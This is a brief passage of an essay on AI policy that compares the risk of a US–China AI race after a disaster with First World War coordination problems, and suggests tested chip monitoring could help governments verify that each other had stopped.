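Some conditions are better than in 1915. The United States and China are not at war, and in September 2026 they announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents, so either could ask the other whether an attack was deliberate. But the AI companies are already racing. After a disaster, each government would have to decide whether to stop without knowing whether the other had, as the armies had to when the Red Cross appealed to them in 1918. Monitoring chips could reduce that uncertainty, but only if engineers and inspectors had tested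 the monitoring beforehand.
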